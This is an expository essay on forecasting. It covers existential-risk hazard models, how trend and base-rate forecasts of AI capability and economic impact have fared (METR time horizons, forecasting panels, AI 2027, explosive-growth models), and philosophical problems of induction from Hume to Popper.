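The third row describes an economy that grows by 2% a year with a constant risk per unit of output. The second describes a weaker link between wealth and danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a similar link in a numerical analysis, where the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and so increases by the same amount each time consumption doubles. The two rows are almost identical for the first sixty years but more than two centuries apart by the end.

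The rows with rising hazards hold only if the rise continues. In the corrected version of the draft, there are about 100,000 actors by year 33. If the number stopped growing at 1,000, the hazard would level off at 1% a year, and the chance of a catastrophe would take about 320 years to reach 95%.

The draft also models each actor's risk as either constant or rising as the technology becomes more powerful. In the rising version, catastrophe becomes almost certain in less than three years, but only because each actor's yearly risk jumps from about 1 in 6,000 to more than 1 in 3. Shortly afterwards the formula gives a probability above 1, which is impossible. Shovelain and Turchin also say the growth could stop if a smaller catastrophe came first and halted technological progress, or if governments licensed only a few actors to use the technology.

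Safety measures could also make each actor less dangerous. If p falls at rate q while the number of actors grows at rate k, the hazard changes at rate k − q. When q is greater than k, the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite:

H(∞) = np/(q − k)

If the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% a year, the risks over all future years add up to 0.1, so the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 10%. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, the catastrophe is certain in the long run. Korzybski would have expected institutions to fall behind technology, but some economists think growth itself can help them get ahead.

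### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study catastrophes that kill everyone or cause an equally complete and permanent loss. They first suppose that the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology A. One can then add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. If people pass through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast, they spend half as long in it and face half the cumulative hazard. If they stop at any level, they live with its hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably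 end in catastrophe.

Faster progress reduces the chance of catastrophe in this model only if advanced technology eventually becomes very safe. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may bring it sooner.

The second part of the argument gives a reason to expect safety to improve. Society can spend part of what it could consume on safety, or forgo it by banning dangerous products. Let A now also measure how much society could consume, and let x be the fraction that it does consume. The hazard is

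δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α says how strongly better technology raises the hazard, and β says how strongly cutting consumption lowers it. With α = 1 and β = 2, a doubling of technology doubles the hazard if people consume all the gains. If they keep consumption at its old level and put the gains into safety, x halves and the hazard falls to half its old level.

A planner chooses x to balance consumption against safety. While people are poor, they value extra consumption so much that the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner starts to spend on safety. The hazard then peaks and eventually declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an **existential risk Kuznets curve**, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality first rises and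 then falls as a country develops.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. If γ is above 1 and technology grows at rate g, the hazard eventually falls each year at the rate

g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

The cumulative hazard is then finite, so humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or levels off above zero, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Economists often estimate that γ is between 1 and 2.

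In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now and in the long run falls by 0.4% a year. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The 65% is illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the date of the peak partly to make the chart clear and took today's hazard from an often-cited figure in climate economics.

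### When faster growth is more dangerous

The argument fails if safety spending does too little to reduce risk. If β is no larger than α, even putting all the gains from new technology into safety can't reduce the hazard, and people can survive only by consuming less and less.

It can also fail when dangerous technology speeds up but safety measures do not. Suppose the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A represents dangerous technology and the denominator represents laws and protective tools, which improve at the same rate however fast technology grows. If A grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and that chance is zero. Korzybski's worry is right in this case. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether faster growth would also speed up safety measures.

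The model also assumes that the planner makes the best choice for society as a whole, but governments that fear one another may not. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft of the model in 2019, Carl Shulman objected that fear of defeat can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. This seems the strongest objection, because a country that holds back bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while every country shares the added safety.

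The evidence from pollution is mixed. The United States has cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90% since 1970 while growing much richer, which fits the model. But world carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in 2024, more than thirty years after governments agreed to address them. Carbon dioxide is probably the better comparison, because it warms the whole planet and human extinction would also affect everyone, while sulphur dioxide mostly harms the region that emits it.

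Spending on safety is rising from a very low level. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also reduces smaller disasters. People spent nothing on the problem 300 years ago because they had hardly thought of it. The increase fits the model, but it doesn't show whether spending is growing fast enough.

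### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The danger may come from discovering technologies rather than from having them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't see a ball's colour before drawing it, and they can't put it back afterwards. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials and large factories, but Bostrom pointed out that physicists did not know this beforehand. He thought a civilization could survive a black ball only with much stronger policing and international cooperation than it has now.

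A long run of harmless inventions is only weakly reassuring. By the 10% standard, a thousand draws without a black ball rule out only chances above about 1 in 430 per draw. Even this limit assumes that future inventions resemble past ones, but more powerful technology could make black balls more common.

If every draw carries the same risk, drawing faster brings a black ball sooner but doesn't change the chance that it is among the next thousand balls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this **transition risk** and the risk from existing technology **state risk**. They add the speed of progress to their hazard function:

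δ = δ̄A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

For a fixed x, faster progress has no effect on the cumulative hazard if ζ = 1, reduces it if ζ < 1, and increases it if ζ > 1. ζ might exceed 1 if researchers who run many experiments at once have less time to learn from each result.

If x responds to the danger, the threshold can be much higher. With the simulation's values for β and γ, a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun reduces the cumulative hazard as long as ζ is below 5. But this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases. It would be much weaker for protective equipment that each laboratory must buy separately.

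When both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed may lie between stopping and going as fast as possible. Suppose that at the present speed, a dangerous stretch of technology carries a cumulative hazard of 0.20 from state risk and 0.05 from transition risk, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the hazard from state risk and doubles the hazard from transition risk, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Quadrupling the present speed brings the total back to 0.25. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". It also says, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that some growth is always safer than none if there is any state risk. We can't use the model to determine whether the present rate is above or below the safest one, since nobody has measured either kind of risk.

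Slower progress may also give people time to learn how to be safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this for AI. Delay alone adds to state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, but safety research during the delay makes every later system less dangerous. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if developers go at full speed. It falls to 8% if they first devote all their computing power to safety and then follow the same path of development, even if safety research is much less productive than assumed. These figures come from one group's judgements about AI rather than data. Still, they show why a pause can help if people use it for safety research, even though stopping forever would not.

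### Thorstad on the time of perils

Many people who worry about extinction believe that the risk is unusually high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. They call the present the **time of perils**. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned both claims. He thinks many estimates of present risk are exaggerated, and in 2022 he argued that supporters had mostly asserted that the risk would fall without defending the claim well.

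The value of reducing risk today depends heavily on this later fall. If extinction risk is 20% in every century, humanity survives four more centuries on average. Halving the risk for this century alone adds only half a century. The gain would be the same if the risk were 1% per century, because the longer expected future exactly offsets the smaller reduction in risk. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving it now adds 100 centuries. Someone who claims that the present matters enormously because the risk is high therefore also needs good reasons to expect the risk to fall.

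The Kuznets curve is one such reason, but it is a theory about how people will respond to wealth, and nobody has observed extinction risk rise and fall. Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version answers his criticism. Even so, their simulation doesn't support a quick end to the danger. Risk would take about 1,300 years to fall from 20% to 0.1% per century at the simulation's long-run rate of decline of 0.4% a year.

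## How have trend and base-rate forecasts of AI fared?

Forecasts about AI are easier to check than forecasts of whether extinction risk will fall, which could take centuries to settle. Many people have published dated forecasts about AI, and results often arrive within a year or two. Some forecasters extended trends in what AI models can do, while others used base rates, reasoning from how slowly new technologies have usually changed the economy. So far, moderate trend forecasts have been fairly accurate about what AI can do, and so have base-rate forecasts about its economic effects.

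### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models mostly on software tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers proposed the **time horizon**, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure length by how long a human expert takes, not by how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. One can write it as

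P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was only about 4 hours. A curve with h = 16 hours and k = 1 fits both figures and gives a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes. METR can't measure 99% horizons well because that would take many more short tasks. But the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon, so Marcus's objection concerns how much AI can do today more than how fast it is improving.

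The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days in its main fit). It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates with a larger set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon grows 3.4-fold in a year, compared with 17-fold at 89 days. Most of the difference comes from leaving out older models, since the full series gave nearly the same doubling time as before, so the growth rate was not stationary. It either jumped around 2024 or had been rising for longer, but a handful of models a year is too few to determine which.

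OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The next table shows that figure extrapolated at three constant growth rates, alongside METR's later estimates.

| Doubling time | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 10 hours | 33 hours |
| 89 days | 18 hours | 94 hours |
| METR's estimate | about 12 hours | about 40 hours |

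The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of four by September, and the forecast from the fastest recent trend was too high by a factor of more than two. The last estimate is less certain than the others because it is secondhand and METR measured it with a new set of tasks. It comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a news report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

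Even a forecast that allowed for some acceleration was too cautious. In early 2026 a METR researcher predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, while the long-run trend implied less than 20 hours. About a month later, the same researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours.

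### When the tests become too easy

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower figure is what the old seven-month trend predicted, and the upper is far above even the 89-day trend, so the result for this model alone could not show whether progress had sped up. The January set had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

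Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark provides almost no information about real work, because its tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Errors in the human times matter more for the level of the time horizons than for their trend. If people who knew a project well would take a tenth as long on every task, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the doubling time would be right. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error grew with task length. For example, if the right time for a task were t^0.8 rather than t, a four-month doubling time would really be five months.

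In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The new tasks are longer, and some are open-ended. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the trend has continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse where success required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models designed new AI tests, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

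The research group Epoch AI avoids relying on a single set of tasks by combining dozens of tests into its **Epoch Capabilities Index**. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a says how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all three together, so it can compare models that took different tests as long as enough of the tests overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

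The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Extrapolating from GPT-5 would have predicted a score of 166 for Astra at the faster rate and 159 at the older one. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, which is close to METR's recent figures. The agreement is encouraging, but both measures depend heavily on tests with checkable answers.

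### What forecasting panels expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on various catastrophic risks to predict progress in AI, among other things. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035, and they put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3%. The experts on AI and related fields gave a median of 2030 and a chance of 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores.

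The institute later checked this question and three others about AI tests. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups did poorly, but this is weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be, because the same improvements in language models led to all four outcomes.

Forecasters in the institute's next study made a similar error over a much shorter period. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

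*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (Sempere, 2023) gives a possible explanation for such errors. Short-range forecasting teaches people that things change more slowly than they expect, which may be a bad habit for long-range questions. Sempere also notes that predicting no change brings a good record until something changes. His example is a catastrophe with a 2% yearly chance. The usual scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 2% every year scores 0.0004 in each quiet year, while one who says 0% scores 0. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, their totals are 0.98 and 1.00. The overconfident forecaster has the better total for 49 years and ends with one only slightly worse, despite having called the event impossible.

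The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. The definition is demanding, since AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

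### Dates that moved in both directions

In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2062. By April 2026, the median had fallen to 2032 (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*). If forecasters use all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a thirty-year fall suggests that they reacted too slowly. But most of that fall had happened by the spring of 2023, and the date stayed roughly the same over the next three years despite rapid progress in AI.

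Another Metaculus question is about when a "weakly general" AI will arrive. The median forecast was around 2026 in the spring of 2023 and August 2028 in July 2026, so the expected wait shrank by only about a year in three years. The question requires a single system to pass a set of tests that include the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and perhaps no company cares to build one. The delay may therefore be partly due to the question's wording rather than AI's abilities.

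The best-known forecast that has proved too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Its forecast of coding ability used METR's trend but allowed each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 27 months, so a small error in the assumed acceleration greatly changes the forecast.

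Measurable progress in 2025 came at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, according to a self-assessment in early 2026. The scenario predicted that a model would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score then was about 75%. Naam writes that the scenario also predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. METR's latest figure is about a week, for tasks that models complete only 50% of the time.

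Naam finds a much larger gap in the companies' own work. He calculates from their published data that AI succeeded 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so *AI 2027* overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap will widen.

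Differences between the two kinds of measurement could explain part of this. METR's human times come from people new to a project, and an expert on that project might be up to ten times as fast. Staff at AI companies also choose which tasks to give to AI. If they give better models harder tasks of the same length, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Even so, Naam's figures are a good reason not to use METR's horizon to forecast how much of someone's job AI can do.

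On another measure, the *AI 2027* scenario may have been too slow. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that its models' capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's wider range for the whole speed-up as 1.3 to 3, with about 80% of it due to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027* and adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

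Outsiders can't check the finding properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

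### Why the economy has changed so little

Firms have adopted AI much more slowly than its test scores have risen. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in the eight months to summer 2026. At a four-month doubling time, METR's time horizon would have quadrupled in that period. If adoption follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, these two survey figures imply that half of firms will be using AI after about three and a half more years. If adoption instead keeps rising by 4 points every eight months, it will take nearly five. The measured share also depends heavily on how the survey defines AI use. Until late 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share was about 10%.

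Economic growth has hardly changed. World output is still growing by about 3% a year, and the American economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025. Anyone who ignored AI and extended the usual growth rates would have made a good forecast so far.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods have to become useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and that the limits are strictest where errors are dangerous, such as in medicine.

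Electricity also supports the reply that slow adoption can suddenly speed up. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, but about half by 1919. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The biggest gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, and manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s. Someone who extended productivity trends from 1910 would have missed that growth.

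AI may also spread faster than electricity because it runs on devices that people already own. A national survey in August 2024 found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. But trying ChatGPT was easy, whereas a hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses has to settle who is liable for mistakes. Data on how deeply firms rely on AI would test the two views better than data on how many firms use it at all.

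### How automating research could make growth explode

Historically, a larger population may have produced more ideas, which supported an even larger population. That loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. If AI could do the work of people, it would restore the loop, because an economy can spend extra output on more computers whatever the birth rate.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy set out this argument in a 2021 report. He defined **explosive growth** as growth in world output of at least 30% a year and gave it at least a 10% chance this century. A simple model shows how it could happen. Suppose machines do all the work, so that output is technology times capital, Y = AK. People invest a share s of output, and research effort is proportional to capital. Ignoring wear, capital and technology grow at the rates

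g_K = sA and g_A = cKA^(−β)

where c is a constant and β again measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that K approaches sA^(β+1)/(c(β+1)). Putting this into the second equation gives

g_A = sA / (β + 1)

The growth rate of technology is now proportional to its level, so growth is hyperbolic. A higher β slows the explosion but can't prevent it, whereas in the model with human researchers it limits growth to a steady rate or less. As with Roodman's extrapolation, infinite output means only that something outside the equations must limit growth.

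In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to this argument, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI follow instructions. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Some AI companies also take the possibility seriously. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers plan for the chance that automated research sets off runaway growth. They assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly relative to inputs such as computing power, but they set no limit on how much could change in a year.

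Economists mostly expect far less. In many low forecasts, AI raises output by a few percent over a decade. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists leave out of their forecasts. The low forecasts also cover only the abilities of recent models, so rapid progress on tests would not necessarily prove them wrong about those models.

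### Nordhaus's tests and the tasks that remain

The model above assumes that machines do everything. If people still have to do some tasks, the result depends on how easily the economy can substitute one kind of task for another. Suppose machines do a share a of tasks, their output is M, and people's output on the rest is H. If substitution is difficult, a possible formula is

Y = 1 / (a/M + (1 − a)/H)

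If M and H start at 1, output also starts at 1. With 30% of tasks automated, even infinitely productive machines raise output by only 43%, because the tasks people still do limit output. With 90% automated, output can rise tenfold. Growth is unlimited only if machines can do every task or if people can easily switch to buying more of what machines produce.

The economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (first circulated in 2015), looked for signs that this second kind of explosion had begun. If computers were replacing other inputs easily enough to cause one, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should take a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Most of his tests were negative. Both of these shares were rising, but so slowly that he thought an explosion was a century or more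 away.

Nordhaus used evidence to test whether growth would accelerate instead of assuming it would stay constant, but his estimate still extends past trends. His data predate modern language models. They might also fail to reveal rapid growth in a new sector while that sector was small, as world totals would in Hanson's theory of growth modes. The tests are most useful if forecasters repeat them, because a lasting acceleration in productivity would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology.

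*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reaches a similar conclusion using a model calibrated on the history of automation in the United States. In the model, growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. The tasks still done by people limit the gains, as in the formula above. The forecast would be much too low if AI took over the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did.

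AI research itself might speed up long before the rest of the economy. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and better software lets the same chips do proportionally more research. Then

g_A = cA^(1−β)

and progress accelerates only if β is below 1. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put 1/β at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last, and progress fades. The available evidence therefore allows both an explosion and a slowdown.

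Researchers also need chips for experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. One version of their model suggested that substitution is easy, but another, which allowed for experiments growing with the size of the best models, suggested that it is barely possible. In the second case, a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion driven by software alone.

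In METR's study of Anthropic, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models improved only about twice as fast. If both figures were right and applied to the whole company, the pace of progress would rise with roughly the 0.28th power of research labour, which suggests severe bottlenecks. But people judge their own productivity badly. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic, though Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

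### How much depends on assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether machines can be truly intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast, and whether technology will grow exponentially. Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, so more technical knowledge will not settle them.

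One explanation for the disagreement about growth compares innovations with the bottlenecks they must overcome. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster, progress is steady if both grow equally fast, and progress accelerates if innovations grow faster. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who limited his forecast of AI's effects to ten years, expect bottlenecks to matter, while Kurzweil expects each innovation to make the next one easier.

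Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have much more to prove, because they need favourable answers to all three questions. If each answer independently had a 70% chance of being favourable, the chance that all three were would be 34%. But sceptics who predict steady growth also need an argument, because innovations and bottlenecks would have to stay in balance. Fisher and Severini criticise Modis on similar grounds. His S-curve had internet use levelling off at about 72%, but use has reached 92% in the United States.

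Their claim that the dispute is not technical also seems too strong. METR's horizon, the value of β and the share of tasks AI has automated can all be measured, though not yet well. Someone who expected research to stay slow after 2025 should take the evidence from Anthropic seriously, and someone who expected AI to do months of work by now should take Naam's figures just as seriously. Assumptions about history matter most for the decades after 2030, when these measurements are little help.

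Fisher and Severini also point out that belief in rapid progress can help bring it about. Companies and governments that expect AGI soon have a strong reason to spend heavily to reach it before their rivals. Part of the trend in AI may therefore depend on how many investors expect it to continue, and a loss of confidence could slow progress even if no technical limit were near.

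## How should a forecaster weigh the past record against reasons to expect change?

The same record often fits several regularities that lead to different forecasts. A forecaster can't choose among them from the data alone, and also needs a reason to expect one of them to continue. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about what such a reason could be, and forecasters likewise dispute how far to trust the record of similar cases.

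### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies any inference from what we have observed to what we haven't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he considered two kinds of argument and rejected both. A demonstrative argument, such as a mathematical proof, fails because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. A probable argument, which appeals to experience, is circular because it already assumes experience is a guide to the future.

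Hume accepted that people make such inferences anyway, and he attributed them to habit. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman recalled the usual complaint that this explains why we make predictions but not what justifies them. Goodman thought Hume was basically right. But Hume's problem affects all forecasts from experience equally, so it can't help anyone choose between them, which is the subject of Goodman's own riddle.

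Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the generalisations "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after that date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue.

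The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the language one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would have to mention the date to define "green".

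Forecasters face a realistic version of this riddle. Suppose the world has had ten wars a decade for a century while its population grew by 1% a year. The number of wars has stayed level, and the number of wars per person has fallen by about 1% a year. Both trends give the same forecast as long as the population keeps growing at that rate. If it stops growing, extrapolating the number of wars still gives ten a decade a century from now, while extrapolating the decline per person gives fewer than four. A forecaster who assumes that things will go on as before still has to choose which trend to continue.

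Goodman answered that we should prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called **entrenched**. "Green" is much better entrenched than "grue". This rule doesn't help with the wars, because researchers have long used both totals and rates per person. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence and neither has better entrenched terms, Goodman's theory gives no reason to prefer either. The rule also favours whatever people are used to extrapolating, which is a weakness when the question is whether something has changed.

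### Facts that justify an extrapolation

Norton (2018), in *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, argues that philosophers have failed to find a universal rule for inductive inference because there isn't one. An inference is justified by facts about its subject. For example, if every past winter in a town has been snowy, that record supports a forecast of snow next winter if the climate there is stable, but not if it is warming.

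A forecast can therefore fail because of bad luck or because the method was wrong. An occasional winter without snow is bad luck in a stable climate, and the forecaster was still right to expect snow, but in a warming climate the forecaster should not have relied on the record. A single snowless winter looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the method was at fault.

Norton also asks how the series 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. It might be the odd numbers, in which case 9 comes next, or the odd primes with 1 added, in which case 11 does. The four numbers don't favour either answer. But Galileo found the same series in the distances that a falling body covers in successive equal intervals of time, and he knew something else about it. The ratios were the same whatever unit of time he used. If the unit is twice as long, the distances pair up:

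1 + 3, 5 + 7, 9 + 11, 13 + 15 = 4, 12, 20, 28 = 4 × (1, 3, 5, 7)

Very few series keep the same pattern when the unit of time changes. For a falling body to do so, the total distance fallen must be proportional to some power of the time. The distances fallen in the first two equal intervals are in the ratio 1 to 3, so that power is 2. Two measurements, together with the fact that the pattern doesn't depend on the unit of time, therefore determine the whole series. Henry Adams's rule of phases does not have this property, since its date for the end of history changes when one counts in months instead of years.

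People learn these background facts from experience too, so Hume's problem applies to them as well, and none can be ultimately proved. But some have much more support than others. A great many experiments support the law that limits how fast the Earth can lose heat, whereas the claim that economies naturally grow by 2% a year is based on a couple of centuries in a few countries. A forecaster therefore has more reason to trust an extrapolation that can be connected to a well-tested fact.

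In the war example, the useful facts would be about how wars start. If the number of governments has stayed the same and each is as likely as before to start a war, the total should remain near ten a decade. If wars per person fell because some cause steadily made people more peaceful, and that cause continues, the total should now start to fall.

### Popper on trends and future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that social forecasters often mistake trends for laws. Unlike a law, which holds everywhere and always, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. His example was population growth, which might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. The growth rate of the world's population peaked and began to fall in the decade after his book appeared.

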